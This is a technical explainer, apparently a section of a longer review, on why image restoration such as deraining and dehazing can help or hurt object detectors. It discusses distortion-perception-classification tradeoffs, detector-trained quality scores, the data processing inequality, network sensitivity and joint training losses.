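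Returning the single most likely image avoids the ghost but can be worse for detection. Blau and Michaeli tried it on noisy pictures made up of handwritten digits and some blank squares. As the noise increased, more of the restored squares came out blank, because the blank was by far the most common single image in the collection. This method might remove distant pedestrians for the same reason, since a distant patch of street is usually empty, but this is only an analogy.

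They also compared 16 programs for enlarging photographs, using NIQE to measure how natural the results looked and six other measures for distortion. Among the programs closest to the best combinations achieved, those with lower distortion produced less natural-looking images. Farther from that limit, one program could beat another on both counts, so under the theorem a poor restoration program can still improve on both.

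Neither quantity measures how well objects can be found. The program that picks at random produces images that look perfectly natural, but it removes half of the pedestrians in such patches and adds one to half of the empty roads.

### Classification errors as a third quantity

Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, added recognition to the theory. They take a classifier $c_0$ that sorts signals into two classes, and ask how low its error rate $\varepsilon$ on the restored signal can be when there are limits on both distortion and the perceptual index:

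$$C(D, P) = \min \varepsilon(\hat X \mid c_0).$$

The minimum is over all restoration programs whose distortion is at most $D$ and whose perceptual index is at most $P$. The theorem has the same form as Blau and Michaeli's. Tightening either limit cannot lower the best achievable error rate, and $C$ is convex if $d$ is convex. The classifier stays fixed, as does a detector trained on clear images in a basic restore-then-detect pipeline.

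Liu, Zhang and Xiong illustrate this with a signal that is a single number. It comes from a normal distribution around −1 in 70% of cases and from one around +1 in the other 30%, both with a standard deviation of 1. Noise with the same standard deviation degrades the signal, and restoration multiplies the noisy number by a constant $a$. The classifier is the best one for the clean signal and assigns anything above 0.42 to the less common class. The figures in the table follow from these settings.

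| $a$ | What it achieves | MSE | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signal left alone | 1.00 | 21.2% |
| 0.8 | Nearly the same spread as the clean signal | 0.72 | 20.9% |
| 0.67 | Lowest MSE | 0.67 | 20.6% |
| 0.5 | Lowest error rate | 0.75 | 20.4% |

No single value of $a$ gives both the lowest MSE and the lowest error rate, but the conflict is tiny. Choosing the value with the lowest MSE raises the error rate by 0.2 percentage points, whereas the noise adds over 7 points to the 13.9% error rate on the clean signal. The theorem shows that a conflict can exist but not how large it is. In this example, every restoration in the table works better than leaving the signal alone.

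Experiments with images also showed this conflict. Liu, Zhang and Xiong added heavy noise to handwritten digits and trained networks to remove it. The training penalty combined squared error, unnatural appearance and the mistakes of a classifier trained on clean digits. When they gave classification mistakes more weight, the error rate fell, but the digits moved further from the originals or looked less natural. Some of them also became easier for the researchers to read, which suggests that even for people, an image can become more legible without looking more natural.

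The conflict seems to require noise. *Task-Oriented Lossy Compression with Data, Perception, and Classification Constraints* (2024) uses a similar toy example and finds tradeoffs between distortion, perception and classification when there is noise. Without noise, leaving the signal unchanged is best on all three measures.

The theory does not explain why deraining lowered detection accuracy. Leaving the image alone counts as a restoration, so the best restoration for a fixed classifier can never be worse than none. The derainers that did harm were far from the best possible ones for those detectors. The theory also concerns sorting signals into two classes, whereas detectors draw boxes around small objects. The proof relies on the error rate being an average over restored images. The number of missed detections at a fixed confidence threshold is also such an average, so the proof should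 carry over to it. The convexity result does not carry over as easily to mAP, which depends on how all the boxes rank together.

They also show that if the classifier is the best possible one for each signal instead of a fixed one, no processing of the degraded signal can lower the classifier's error rate, because restoring and then classifying is one way of classifying the degraded signal. In the toy example, moving the classifier's threshold from 0.42 to 0.85 gives the same 20.4% error rate on the untouched signal as the best restoration. Liu, Zhang and Xiong therefore advise against restoration if someone knows how the signal was degraded and can train a classifier on it directly. If not, they recommend keeping the classifier and training the restoration program to reduce the classifier's errors.

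### Scores that learn from detectors

One remedy for cases where PSNR fails is a quality score trained on detector results instead of human judgments. Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025) built a large dataset for this purpose in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*. For detection, they made 250 damaged versions of each of 5,000 COCO photographs, using ten kinds of damage that include fog and snow but not rain or dust. The damage is even across the image in some versions and heavier on the objects or the background in others.

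They then ran 20 detectors on all 1.25 million images. They gave each image a consistency label, which measures how closely the detectors' boxes match the ones they drew on the undamaged photograph, and an accuracy label, which measures how closely the detectors' boxes match the true boxes. A composite label combines the two. The trained scores are neural networks that learn to predict the label from the damaged image alone, so after training they need neither the undamaged photograph nor any boxes.

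The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the composite label for detection, on photographs Wang and colleagues kept out of training. A value of 1 means the score ranks the images in the same order as the detectors' results, and 0 means no relation. LPIPS compares features that a neural network extracts from the image and its reference, MANIQA predicts human ratings without a reference, and RA-MIQA is the score the researchers trained themselves. ResNet-18 is a small standard network they trained on the same labels.

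| Score | All images | Even damage | More on objects | More on background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| SSIM | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| LPIPS | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| MANIQA | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-18, trained | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| RA-MIQA | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.72 |

PSNR predicts an image's usefulness to a detector moderately well when damage is even but poorly when it is uneven, as the example of the erased pedestrian suggests. In a similar image from the collection, the objects are badly damaged but the background is nearly intact. Its SSIM is 0.81, but the detectors' accuracy on it is only 0.046. Most of the improvement over PSNR comes from training on detectors' results, since even ResNet-18 reaches 0.75.

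These correlations probably understate how well PSNR would choose between two restorations of the same frame. They pool thousands of different photographs, and detection accuracy is low on a crowded street at any PSNR. The consistency label removes part of this effect, and PSNR correlates more strongly with it (0.37) than with accuracy (0.22).

The trained scores have weaknesses that matter for bad weather. Averaged over six of them, the correlation was lowest for fog, at 0.61, compared with 0.74 for snow and 0.86 for random noise. The scores were also less reliable on slight damage than on severe damage, which matters because a good restoration often differs only slightly from the untouched image. The collection contains damaged images but no restored ones, so a score might not detect typical restoration faults, such as halos or invented detail.

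*Embodied Multimedia* (2026), a tutorial, also reports that scores designed for people correlate poorly with machine performance, on a Machine Preference Database with over 2.25 million annotated samples. In *Machine vision-aware quality metrics for compressed image and video assessment*, Dremin, Kozhemyakov and colleagues (2024) tested almost 40 scores on compressed COCO images, using a small YOLOv5 detector. The best reached a rank correlation of only 0.24.

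They then trained their own score, and the correlation depended heavily on what it was trained to predict. When the target was the average IoU over a whole image, the correlation was only 0.29 to 0.37, because the average hides individual missed objects. Predicting each object's IoU separately gave 0.5 to 0.6, and predicting how much each object's IoU changed after compression gave 0.89 for object detection. This last target isolates the damage from compression, whereas the first two also depend on how hard the objects were to detect in the first place. The score takes a third to a fifth as much computation as the detectors.

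### Transfer to another detector

It is less clear whether such a score works for a detector it has not learned from. Dremin and colleagues found that the changes in IoU correlate poorly between detectors, so a score that learns from one detector generalises badly to others. Wang and colleagues are more optimistic. They repeatedly split their detectors at random into groups of 80% and 20%, and found correlations of 0.94 to 0.96 between the labels computed from each group.

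But these figures compare averages over groups, and averaging cancels the peculiarities of single detectors. With 16 detectors in one group and 4 in the other, and a correlation $r$ between any two detectors, the averages would correlate at roughly

$$\frac{8r}{\sqrt{(1 + 15r)(1 + 3r)}}.$$

This comes to 0.94 for $r = 0.7$ and 0.96 for $r = 0.8$. The reported agreement is therefore what we would expect if single detectors agreed at about 0.7 to 0.8, which is good but leaves many images on which they differ. That is still much better agreement than Dremin and colleagues found. Heavy damage to whole images probably affects all detectors alike, whereas the effect of compression on one object may depend on details of the detector.

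Wang and colleagues tested the trained scores on new images, but the labels came from the same detectors as in training. The results therefore do not show how well a score would predict the performance of one detector that was not used in training, which a manufacturer would need to know. Transfer between tasks was uneven, as RA-MIQA trained on detection had a correlation of 0.81 with segmentation results but only 0.46 with image classification results.

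### When natural-looking images do better

Some evidence suggests that looking natural matters more for recognition than closely matching the original image. *Bridging the Gap Between Computational Photography and Visual Recognition* (VidalMata, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) presents a benchmark of video from drones, gliders and the ground, and reviews earlier tests of restoration for recognition. It cites Sajjadi and colleagues, who found higher classification accuracy with methods whose images looked better, despite low PSNR, a measure of closeness to the original. Gondal and colleagues observed a similar link between how good an image looks and how well programs recognise the object in it.

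This makes sense for a classifier trained on ordinary photographs, because it has learned from sharp edges and texture, which the blurry estimate with the lowest MSE lacks. If restored images had exactly the same distribution as natural ones, they would contain no unfamiliar patterns, but they might contain the wrong object. A natural look should therefore help most when the degraded image clearly shows what is there and lacks only fine detail. It becomes risky when the program has to guess whether a pedestrian is present.

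The detection results are mixed on whether natural-looking images help a detector. In the 2019 rain experiment, people preferred the images from DID-MDN, but YOLO-V3 did better on those from DDN, which had a higher PSNR. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, LPIPS predicted detection better than PSNR did, which seems to favor natural-looking images. But MANIQA, which judges an image without a reference, did no better than LPIPS and not much better than SSIM. LPIPS may have an advantage because it compares neural-network features, which resemble what a detector computes, rather than because it favors natural-looking images.

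### The same image with different detectors

The toy example of Liu, Zhang and Xiong shows that usefulness depends on the classifier as well as the image. Halving the noisy signal lowers the error rate from 21.2% to 20.4% for the classifier with its threshold at 0.42, but raises it from 20.4% to 22.6% for the one with its threshold at 0.85, which suits the signal before halving. Because the signals are the same in both cases, a score computed from them alone must rank the two versions the same way each time, so it must be wrong for one of the classifiers.

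Restoration can likewise help one real detector but not another. In the 2019 rain experiment, the deraining method CGAN improved Faster R-CNN's results on the driving images but worsened YOLO-V3's. In the drone-tracking tests, restoring images with heavy fog helped detectors trained on clear images but not those trained on foggy ones.

The image itself sets an upper limit on how well any detector can do. If a restoration program removes every trace of a pedestrian, a detector can only guess that he is there, and no further processing can recover him. The limit is high for the noisy image, but how close a detector comes to it depends on its training. A score learned from many detectors estimates what is typical of that group, so it could help an engineer discard poor restoration settings with little effort. To choose among the rest, the engineer has to run the detector that the vehicle will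 use. VidalMata and colleagues go further and suggest that when images are restored for recognition, recognition performance is the only measure worth considering.

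## Why a cleaner image can be harder for a detector

Running the detector on restored images shows whether restoration made it less accurate, but not why. Restoration may remove information about the objects, or produce images unlike those the detector was trained on. It may also change or invent details, or leave small errors that strongly affect the detector. The remedy depends on the cause, because retraining can help a detector handle unfamiliar images but cannot recover lost information.

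### Why an ideal detector gains nothing

Let $X$ be the image from the camera, $Y$ what is really in the scene, and $g$ the restoration program. The mutual information

$$I(Y; X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(X, Y)}{p(X)\,p(Y)}\right]$$

measures in bits how much the image reveals about the scene. If the only question is whether a pedestrian is present, and both answers are equally likely, it ranges from 0 (the image reveals nothing) to 1 (the image settles the question). The data processing inequality states that

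$$I(Y; g(X)) \le I(Y; X).$$

To prove it, write the information in both images together in two ways:

$$I(Y; X, g(X)) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; g(X) \mid X) = I(Y; g(X)) + I(Y; X \mid g(X)).$$

$X$ determines $g(X)$, so $I(Y; g(X) \mid X)$ is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so the inequality follows. The two sides are equal only when the restored image keeps all the information about $Y$ in the original.

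Liu, Zhang and Xiong proved the matching rule for error rates, which is that no processing helps the best possible classifier. Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove it again in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* The same reasoning extends to an ideal detector's recall and mAP.

A restoration program adds knowledge about streets in general, learned from thousands of clear images, but an ideal detector would already have that knowledge. The inequality stops applying if the restorer receives information the detector does not. FluidRain uses neighbouring video frames and RainDancer uses a second sensor, so either could help even an ideal detector that receives one ordinary frame at a time.

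The inequality does not imply that restoration will do harm. A reversible step, such as doubling every pixel value, loses no information. The program loses information only when it turns images of different scenes into the same output, or into outputs that are harder to tell apart.

### An object among 25 pixels

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an object is present half the time and brightens one known pixel by 10 grey levels, while random noise with a standard deviation of 10 affects each pixel independently. The best a detector can do is to report an object whenever that pixel is more than 5 levels above the background. In general, if the object adds $s$ levels and the noise is $\sigma$, the best threshold is $s/2$ and

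$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{s}{2\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Here that is $\Phi(0.5)$, or 69%.

A crude denoiser might replace a block of 25 pixels with their average. The noise then drops from 10 levels to 2, and the block looks much smoother. But averaging also reduces the object's signal from 10 levels to 0.4. Even with the best new threshold, the accuracy is $\Phi(0.1)$, or 54%, barely better than guessing. The mutual information falls from 0.16 bits to 0.007.

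The result is different if the object fills more of the block and brightens each of its pixels by 10 levels:

| Pixels the object fills | Detector that reads one pixel | Detector that reads all the object's pixels | Either detector, after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 69% | 54% |
| 5 | 69% | 87% | 69% |
| 25 | 69% | 99% | 99% |

When the object fills all 25 pixels, averaging raises the one-pixel detector from 69% to 99%. It doesn't help the detector that reads all 25, because that detector can do the averaging itself. For the one-pixel detector, averaging helps when the object fills more than five pixels, makes no difference at exactly five, and hurts when it fills fewer.

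The same program can therefore help a weak detector find large objects, make it miss small ones, and fail to help a strong detector. Real restoration programs smooth less where they find an edge, but they still have to treat each faint speck as either noise or part of the scene. The two are hardest to tell apart when objects are small and distant.

### Why real detectors may still gain

Real detectors are not ideal, because they learn from a limited number of examples. Turgeman and Tirer show that processing the images can therefore help, even if the training and test images have the same kind of damage.

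Their theory concerns two equally common classes of data. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, drawn from a normal distribution around $\mu$ for one class and around $-\mu$ for the other, with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The ratio $S = \lVert\mu\rVert^2/\sigma^2$ measures how well separated the classes are. A classifier that knew $\mu$ would assign each example to the nearer centre and err with probability $Q(\sqrt{S})$, where $Q(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The classifier in the theory has to estimate the two centres from $N$ training examples of each class, and its error rate is approximately

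$$Q\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{d}{2S}\right) + \frac{d}{4SN^2}}}\right).$$

The processing step reduces each example to $k$ numbers, with $k$ smaller than $d$, and keeps the direction in which the classes differ. This leaves $S$ unchanged and replaces $d$ with $k$ in the formula. Both terms containing $d$ raise the error rate, so the processing lowers it for every finite $N$. The classifier has fewer numbers to estimate, and the ones removed did not help tell the classes apart.

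For $S = 2.25$, and with 2,000 numbers reduced to 1,000, the formula gives these error rates:

| Training examples per class | Raw data | Processed data |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 31.8% | 26.1% |
| 500 | 13.8% | 10.6% |
| 5,000 | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% |

The last row is the case the data processing inequality covers, so the two results do not conflict. The theorem compares approximate error rates, and for large $N$ the gap between them could be smaller than the error of the approximation. However, when Turgeman and Tirer simulated this setting with 100 trials per case, the results closely matched the formula.

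The processing step in the theorem is also unusually good, because it discards only useless directions. Turgeman and Tirer prove that a program can learn this step from enough examples without class labels. The help therefore comes from outside the labelled training set, much as a restoration program learns from images without bounding boxes. The theorem guarantees that some helpful processing exists, but it does not show that a given derainer helps.

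They then tested real denoising on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added the same level of random noise to the training and test images and trained a standard network, ResNet18, on either the noisy images or denoised versions of them. The denoiser, DnCNN, was trained on 15,000 clean images outside the classifier's training set. The table gives the error rates at the lower of two noise levels, averaged over six training runs.

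| Labelled training images | Noisy images | Denoised images |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 63.3% |
| 5,000 | 60.4% | 49.8% |
| 10,000 | 46.2% | 42.4% |
| 35,000 | 35.8% | 33.8% |

Denoising helped at every dataset size. It removed 18% of the errors at 5,000 images, where it helped most, and 5% at 35,000. The same network reached an error rate of 10% on clean images, so even at its best, denoising left most of the errors caused by noise. A denoiser trained on noisy images alone gave similar results, so clean images were not essential for training it.

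At the higher noise level, the largest relative gain was smaller, about 14%, although one might expect processing to help most on the worst images. This result agrees with another theorem in the paper, that the greatest possible relative gain rises as the classes become easier to separate.

These experiments cover only classification. Turgeman and Tirer found that encoding, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, worked better than denoising on CIFAR-10, but they warn that this may not hold for object detection, which requires locating objects.

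*Rethinking Satellite Image Restoration for Onboard AI* (2026) reports a comparable test for detection, using three copies of the small detector YOLOv11n, one trained on reference satellite images, one on degraded versions and one on restored versions. With milder degradation, the detector trained on restored images almost matched the one trained on the references. With stronger degradation, it reached an mAP of 72.4% and came much closer to the reference score than the detector trained on degraded images did. The degradation came from a simulated satellite camera, so the result may not apply to rain.

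In face recognition, restoration can help less once the recogniser has trained on poor images. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Restore What Matters*, studied faces filmed from far away through turbulent air, which blurs and warps the picture. For a recogniser trained with ordinary photographs, restoration raised the share of people correctly placed among the top 20 matches from 65.1% to 67.2%. After training that included low-quality images, the share was 73.9% without restoration and 74.5% with it. The extra training alone raised the share about four times as much as restoration alone.

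This suggests that restoration can help a detector trained on few labelled images of bad weather, provided that the restoration preserves what distinguishes the objects. Labelled images of heavy rain or snow are scarce, so having few of them to train on is realistic. But Turgeman and Tirer retrained the classifier on the denoised images, whereas the detector in the rain experiments was not retrained.

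### Images that are neither clear nor rainy

An unchanged detector can do worse on restored images even if restoration has removed no information the detector uses. In the example of the object that fills five pixels of the block, the detector reads one pixel and reports an object above 5 levels. After averaging, the object adds 2 levels and the noise is also 2 levels. If the threshold were lowered to 1, the detector would be right 69% of the time, as before. With the old threshold of 5, it has almost no false alarms, but it finds only 7% of the objects instead of 69%.

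A real detector has millions of such settings instead of one threshold, all fitted to its training images. A difference between those images and the ones it later receives is called domain shift. Restoration is supposed to reduce this shift, and Turgeman and Tirer treat it as obvious that processing helps a fixed classifier when it does so. But restoration can also increase the shift by leaving smooth patches and odd edges.

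Comparing two detectors would separate this mismatch from lost information. Let $A_c$ be the accuracy of a detector trained on clear images and $A_g$ that of the same design trained on restored ones. Then

$$A_c(\text{clear}) - A_c(\text{restored}) = \big[A_c(\text{clear}) - A_g(\text{restored})\big] + \big[A_g(\text{restored}) - A_c(\text{restored})\big].$$

The second bracket is the performance lost to mismatch, which retraining removes. The first bracket is the loss that remains after retraining. It comes mainly from information that the weather or the restoration program has destroyed, though limited training data can add to it.

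*CoRE-UIR* (2026), which presents a restoration program for aerial images, trained the detector YOLO11s on clean images only, then tested it without further training on clean, degraded and restored versions of the test images. Restoration recovered 75.7% of the mAP lost to simulated degradation at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and 73.4% under the stricter COCO measure. It also improved detection on real degraded images.

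About a quarter of the loss therefore remained. Part of it could be mismatch, but measuring how much would require a detector trained on the restored images. In the satellite experiment, such a detector did nearly as well as one trained on the references when the degradation was mild, so the first bracket was small there. The two experiments used different images and different damage, so subtracting one result from the other would be meaningless.

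Mismatch would explain why restoration did so much harm in ordinary rain. Rain barely lowered the detectors' scores on BDD100K, which suggests that rainy images were already close to those the detectors were trained on. A derainer would then have had little mismatch to remove and could easily have added some. Pouladi and colleagues proposed the same explanation for their results in fog. It is plausible for rain but untested, because neither of the early deraining studies retrained its detectors.

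### Smoothed edges

Hnewa and Radha blamed their losses on smoothing, which reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels that a detector's early filters respond to. If two flat areas meet at a sharp edge and differ by 40 levels, averaging over three pixels turns the edge into a ramp with steps of about 13 levels. A filter that compares adjacent pixels then responds a third as strongly.

Averaging neighboring pixels reduces the contrast of thin objects as well as their sharpness. Suppose a pedestrian's leg is 2 pixels wide and 30 levels darker than the road. Averaging over five pixels across the leg leaves it at most 12 levels darker. A car 100 pixels wide keeps its full contrast except near its outline.

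Smoothing can both remove information and make images differ from those the detector was trained on. A detector trained on smoothed images can learn to respond to weaker edges, but it cannot recover a difference that has become smaller than the remaining noise or the rounding of pixel values.

Some measurements support the idea that restoration harms the detection of small objects most, though they come from darkened images instead of rainy ones. In *Delving into Cascaded Instability*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) artificially darkened COCO photographs and ran the detector YOLOv8 with and without InstructIR, a program that restores images with several kinds of damage. Restoration hardly changed the overall mAP, from 31.3 to 31.1, but the score for small objects fell from 16.5 to 15.0, while the score for large ones rose from 45.1 to 46.5. The 25-pixel example shows the same pattern.

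The program improved the scores for objects of all sizes by similar proportions on hazy versions of the same photographs, so restoration does not inevitably smooth small objects away. In haze, the contrast it restored evidently outweighed any detail it removed. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much the restored images were smoothed, so the darkness result is consistent with the smoothing explanation but does not prove it.

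### Detail that restoration removes or invents

Statisticians call what a restoration program has learned about typical images its prior. The less the camera recorded, the more the result depends on it. Suppose a dark smudge in the rain is 20 times as likely to appear if a pedestrian is there as if the road is empty, but only one patch of road in a hundred contains a pedestrian. The probability of a pedestrian is then

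$$\frac{20 \times 0.01}{20 \times 0.01 + 1 \times 0.99} \approx 17\%.$$

When a smudge could be a pedestrian but is more likely to be empty road, a program that returns the most likely image will replace it with empty road. Given the original image, a detector could have reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.17, and a cautious vehicle could have slowed down. Once the smudge is removed, the detector can no longer give that warning. The program chooses the more probable image without accounting for missing a pedestrian being worse than raising a false alarm.

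A program that minimises squared error would instead leave a faint shape with about 17% of the pedestrian's contrast. The image would look worse, but it would preserve evidence that a pedestrian may be there. A detector trained on such images could learn what the faint shape means, but one trained only on clear photographs would probably ignore it.

Guo and colleagues describe the same problem with faces. Restoration programs tend to rely on the assumptions that skin is smooth, faces are symmetrical and features are in their usual places, which can be wrong for a particular person. The restored face may then look better but less like that person. In one of their examples, the picture became visibly clearer but its similarity score fell. In another, the picture looked almost the same, but the correct person dropped far down the list of matches.

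On average, the effects were small and mixed. Restoring every video raised the share of people correctly accepted in one-to-one checks from 62.6% to 63.5%, but lowered the share ranked among the top 20 matches from 87.2% to 86.5%. When the system also had to reject strangers, the share of enrolled people it failed to identify rose from 51.2% to 51.6%.

In a set of 1,689 videos, 63.5% had the right person ranked first both before and after restoration, so Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict when restoration would be useful and skipped it for about 70% of the videos. The failure rate in the test with strangers fell to 49.9%. The top-20 result recovered to 86.9%, still slightly below the result with no restoration.

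Restoration can also cause object detectors to make mistakes. In one example from *TaskGuard*, a detector correctly identified a cow in a rainy image, but after deraining it called the cow a horse, with higher confidence. The derained image looked cleaner and was still very similar to the rainy one. In another example, restoration led the detector to report a nonexistent car in a corner of the image. These are selected examples, so they show that such errors happen but not how often. The false alarms in one of Pouladi and colleagues' restored drone videos may have the same cause.

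### Small errors and sensitive detectors

Zhao and colleagues propose a different explanation, that the detector magnifies small errors left by restoration. They measure sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant. A network $f$ has Lipschitz constant $C$ if $C$ is the smallest number for which

$$\lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert \le C\, \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

holds for every pair of inputs. If $C$ is 3, a small change to the input can change the output by at most three times as much. For a smooth network, $C$ is the largest value that the norm of the Jacobian reaches over all inputs. The Jacobian is the table of rates at which each output number changes with each input number, and its norm is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a small change.

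When one network feeds another, their constants multiply to give an upper limit for the pair:

$$C_{\text{pipeline}} \le C_{\text{restorer}} \times C_{\text{detector}}.$$

Zhao and colleagues measured Jacobian norms on photographs with simulated haze, using the dehazer ConvIR and the detector YOLOv8. The dehazer's norm ranged from 1 to 3.5 per image, and the detector's was nearly ten times as large. If the two norms were 3 and 30, the dehazer and detector together could amplify a slight change in the haze by a factor of up to 90.

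They also compared the detector's internal features for pairs of images with slightly different haze. In the restore-then-detect pipeline, nearly half the features shifted. The final output can change even more abruptly, since a box whose confidence falls from 0.51 to 0.49 disappears if the threshold is 0.5. In a vehicle, this could make the detector repeatedly lose and regain an object as the fog drifts.

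The measurements are real, but the factor of ten means less than it seems to. The dehazer outputs pixel values and the detector outputs quantities such as box positions, so the norms of their Jacobians have different units. If a detector gives box positions in pixels on an image 640 pixels wide, that part of its Jacobian is 640 times as large as if it gave the same positions as fractions of the width.

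Even a perfect dehazer has to magnify differences by $1/t$, because the fog formula divides by the transmission $t$, so the dehazer's amplification is not a defect either. The measured range of 1 to 3.5 matches the formula for transmissions between 100% and 29%.

### Whether sensitivity explains the losses

A sensitive detector is sensitive to rain as well as to restoration errors. Let $x$ be the clear image, $y$ the rainy one and $\hat{x}$ the restored one. The Lipschitz constant limits the damage in both cases:

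$$\lVert f(y) - f(x) \rVert \le C\,\lVert y - x \rVert, \qquad \lVert f(\hat{x}) - f(x) \rVert \le C\,\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert.$$

If restoration brings the image closer to the clear one, the limit on the damage becomes smaller, however large $C$ is. So a large $C$ alone is no reason to expect restoration to do harm.

Restoration can harm detection when the detector is more sensitive to some changes in the image than to others. Suppose that rain changes an image by 20 units, and each unit lowers the confidence for a pedestrian by 0.005. The confidence falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If restoration leaves an error of only 5 units, but of a kind that lowers the confidence by 0.05 per unit, the confidence is 0.45. A vehicle with a threshold of 0.5 then misses the pedestrian, although the PSNR has risen by 12 decibels. The effect on detection depends on the direction of the error as well as its size,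 which is the idea behind *TaskGuard*. The Lipschitz constant describes the sensitivity only in the worst direction.

The detection results of Zhao and colleagues do not fit their explanation well either. The table shows mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, with ConvIR as the restorer for haze and Retinexformer for darkness. LR-YOLOv8 is their own proposed solution. The plain YOLOv8 in the first row was apparently trained only on clear images, judging by its low score in simulated haze.

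| Method | Simulated haze | Real haze | Simulated darkness | Real darkness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 alone | 54.3 | 45.3 | 63.4 | 50.0 |
| Restoration, then YOLOv8 | 80.5 | 49.3 | 67.8 | 47.6 |
| LR-YOLOv8 | 83.3 | 53.2 | 71.7 | 54.5 |

Amplified errors are probably not the main problem, because the restore-then-detect pipeline gained 26 points in simulated haze, where Zhao and colleagues measured the sensitivity. Its score also rose from 53.1 to 79.9 in simulated rain and from 60.8 to 80.5 in simulated snow. In real conditions, it gained only 4 points in haze and lost 2.4 in darkness.

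The sharp difference between results on simulated and real images is probably due to the restorer. It was trained on the simulated damage and could remove it accurately, but it was not trained on real haze or darkness. Other detectors show the same difference. ConvIR raised the score of the transformer RT-DETR from 51.5 to 76.0 in simulated haze but left it at 43.7 in real haze. Faster R-CNN gained 9.4 points in simulated haze and 0.9 in real haze.

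This agrees with the experiments on rain, where derainers helped much more when they were trained on the same kind of rain as in the test. The detector's sensitivity may well contribute, since small errors from any source would not affect an insensitive detector. But sensitivity cannot explain why the same detector design gains so much in one setting and loses in another.

Zhao and colleagues also apply the idea to training, by measuring how sharply a network's output changes when its parameters change. They again found the detector far more sensitive than the restorer, and argue that this makes the two hard to train together. Even if they are right, this cannot explain lost accuracy in pipelines whose two parts were trained separately.

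### A detector that learns to restore

The remedy of Zhao and colleagues, called LR-YOLO, does not clean the image before detection. During training, the first three stages of the detector also feed a small extra network that tries to reproduce the clear image. The detector never reads this restored image. It benefits, if at all, because its early stages have learned features that are good for restoration as well as for detection. Training minimises

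$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{res}} + 0.01\,\lVert \nabla_\theta f_\theta(x) \rVert,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}}$ is the penalty for detection errors, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{res}}$ the penalty for differences from the clear image, and $\theta$ the detector's internal numbers. The last term discourages the detector from depending too sharply on those numbers.

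LR-YOLO had the best score in all four settings in the table. It also adds little computation, with 0.52 million extra parameters compared with 5.53 million for ConvIR. Much of its advantage over plain YOLOv8 in real haze came from training on hazy images. YOLOv8 trained that way, without the two extra terms, scored 49.3, the same as the pipeline with ConvIR. Adding only the restoration term raised the score to 51.3, adding only the last term raised it to 50.1, and adding both raised it to 53.2.

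It is less clear that LR-YOLO works by making the detector less sensitive. Zhao and colleagues offer a proof that the restoration term lowers the Lipschitz constant, but it assumes that a training step that reduces the restoration penalty also reduces the constant, which is most of what the proof was supposed to show. They also tracked both kinds of sensitivity during training and saw them fall, which is better evidence.

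They also tried two established ways of making a network less sensitive. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify its input, scored 50.1 in real haze, only 0.8 points above the baseline. Training on images with deliberately misleading noise scored 40.8, well below the baseline. The second result is weaker evidence, because that kind of training often lowers accuracy on unaltered images. But if low sensitivity were the main benefit, spectral normalisation should have come closer to LR-YOLO's 53.2. Most of LR-YOLO's gain may come from the clear images, which expose the early stages of the detector to detail that the haze hid.

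## Restoration trained to serve the detector

A derainer trained only on pixel differences is penalized equally for blurring a pedestrian and for an error of the same size in the sky. Joint training adds the detector's errors to that penalty, so the restorer also learns from missed detections. The resulting models usually beat restore-then-detect pipelines. However, they have also trained on bad-weather images, while the detector in such a pipeline often has not, so some of the gain may not come from restoration.

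### A loss with two parts

The usual training penalty, or loss, is

$$L = L_{\text{detection}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{restoration}}.$$

$L_{\text{detection}}$ penalises wrong classes and badly placed boxes, $L_{\text{restoration}}$ penalises differences from the clear image, and $\lambda$ is a weight that the engineer chooses. At each training step, the restorer turns a foggy image into a restored image $\hat x$, and the detector draws boxes on it. The training software then works backwards through the detector to find how each pixel of $\hat x$ affected the detection loss, and from there to the restorer's internal numbers $\theta$:

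$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{detection}}}{\partial \hat x} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{restoration}}}{\partial \hat x}\right)\frac{\partial \hat x}{\partial \theta}.$$

It changes $\theta$ slightly in the direction that lowers $L$ and moves on to the next image.

The earlier example of the erased pedestrian shows what $\lambda$ does. One restored frame was perfect except for a missing pedestrian, while the other kept him but had noise of about 10 levels everywhere. Suppose the detector gives the pedestrian a confidence of 0.05 in the first frame and 0.80 in the second. A common detection loss is minus the logarithm of the confidence, which is 3.0 for the first frame and 0.2 for the second. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the mean squared errors are about 0.000015 and 0.0015. The noisy frame then has the lower total loss when $\lambda$ is below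 about 1,800. Above that, the frame without the pedestrian has the lower loss, so training would push towards it. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the threshold is about 0.028, so values of $\lambda$ from different papers are not comparable.

As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the restored image no longer has to resemble a clear one, and the restorer becomes a few extra layers at the front of the detector. As $\lambda$ grows large, the restorer is trained almost entirely for ordinary restoration. A separate detector still learns from its own errors in that case, because the restoration loss does not depend on the detector's parameters. If the two tasks share layers, though, those layers are trained mainly for restoration, and detection has to use the features they produce.

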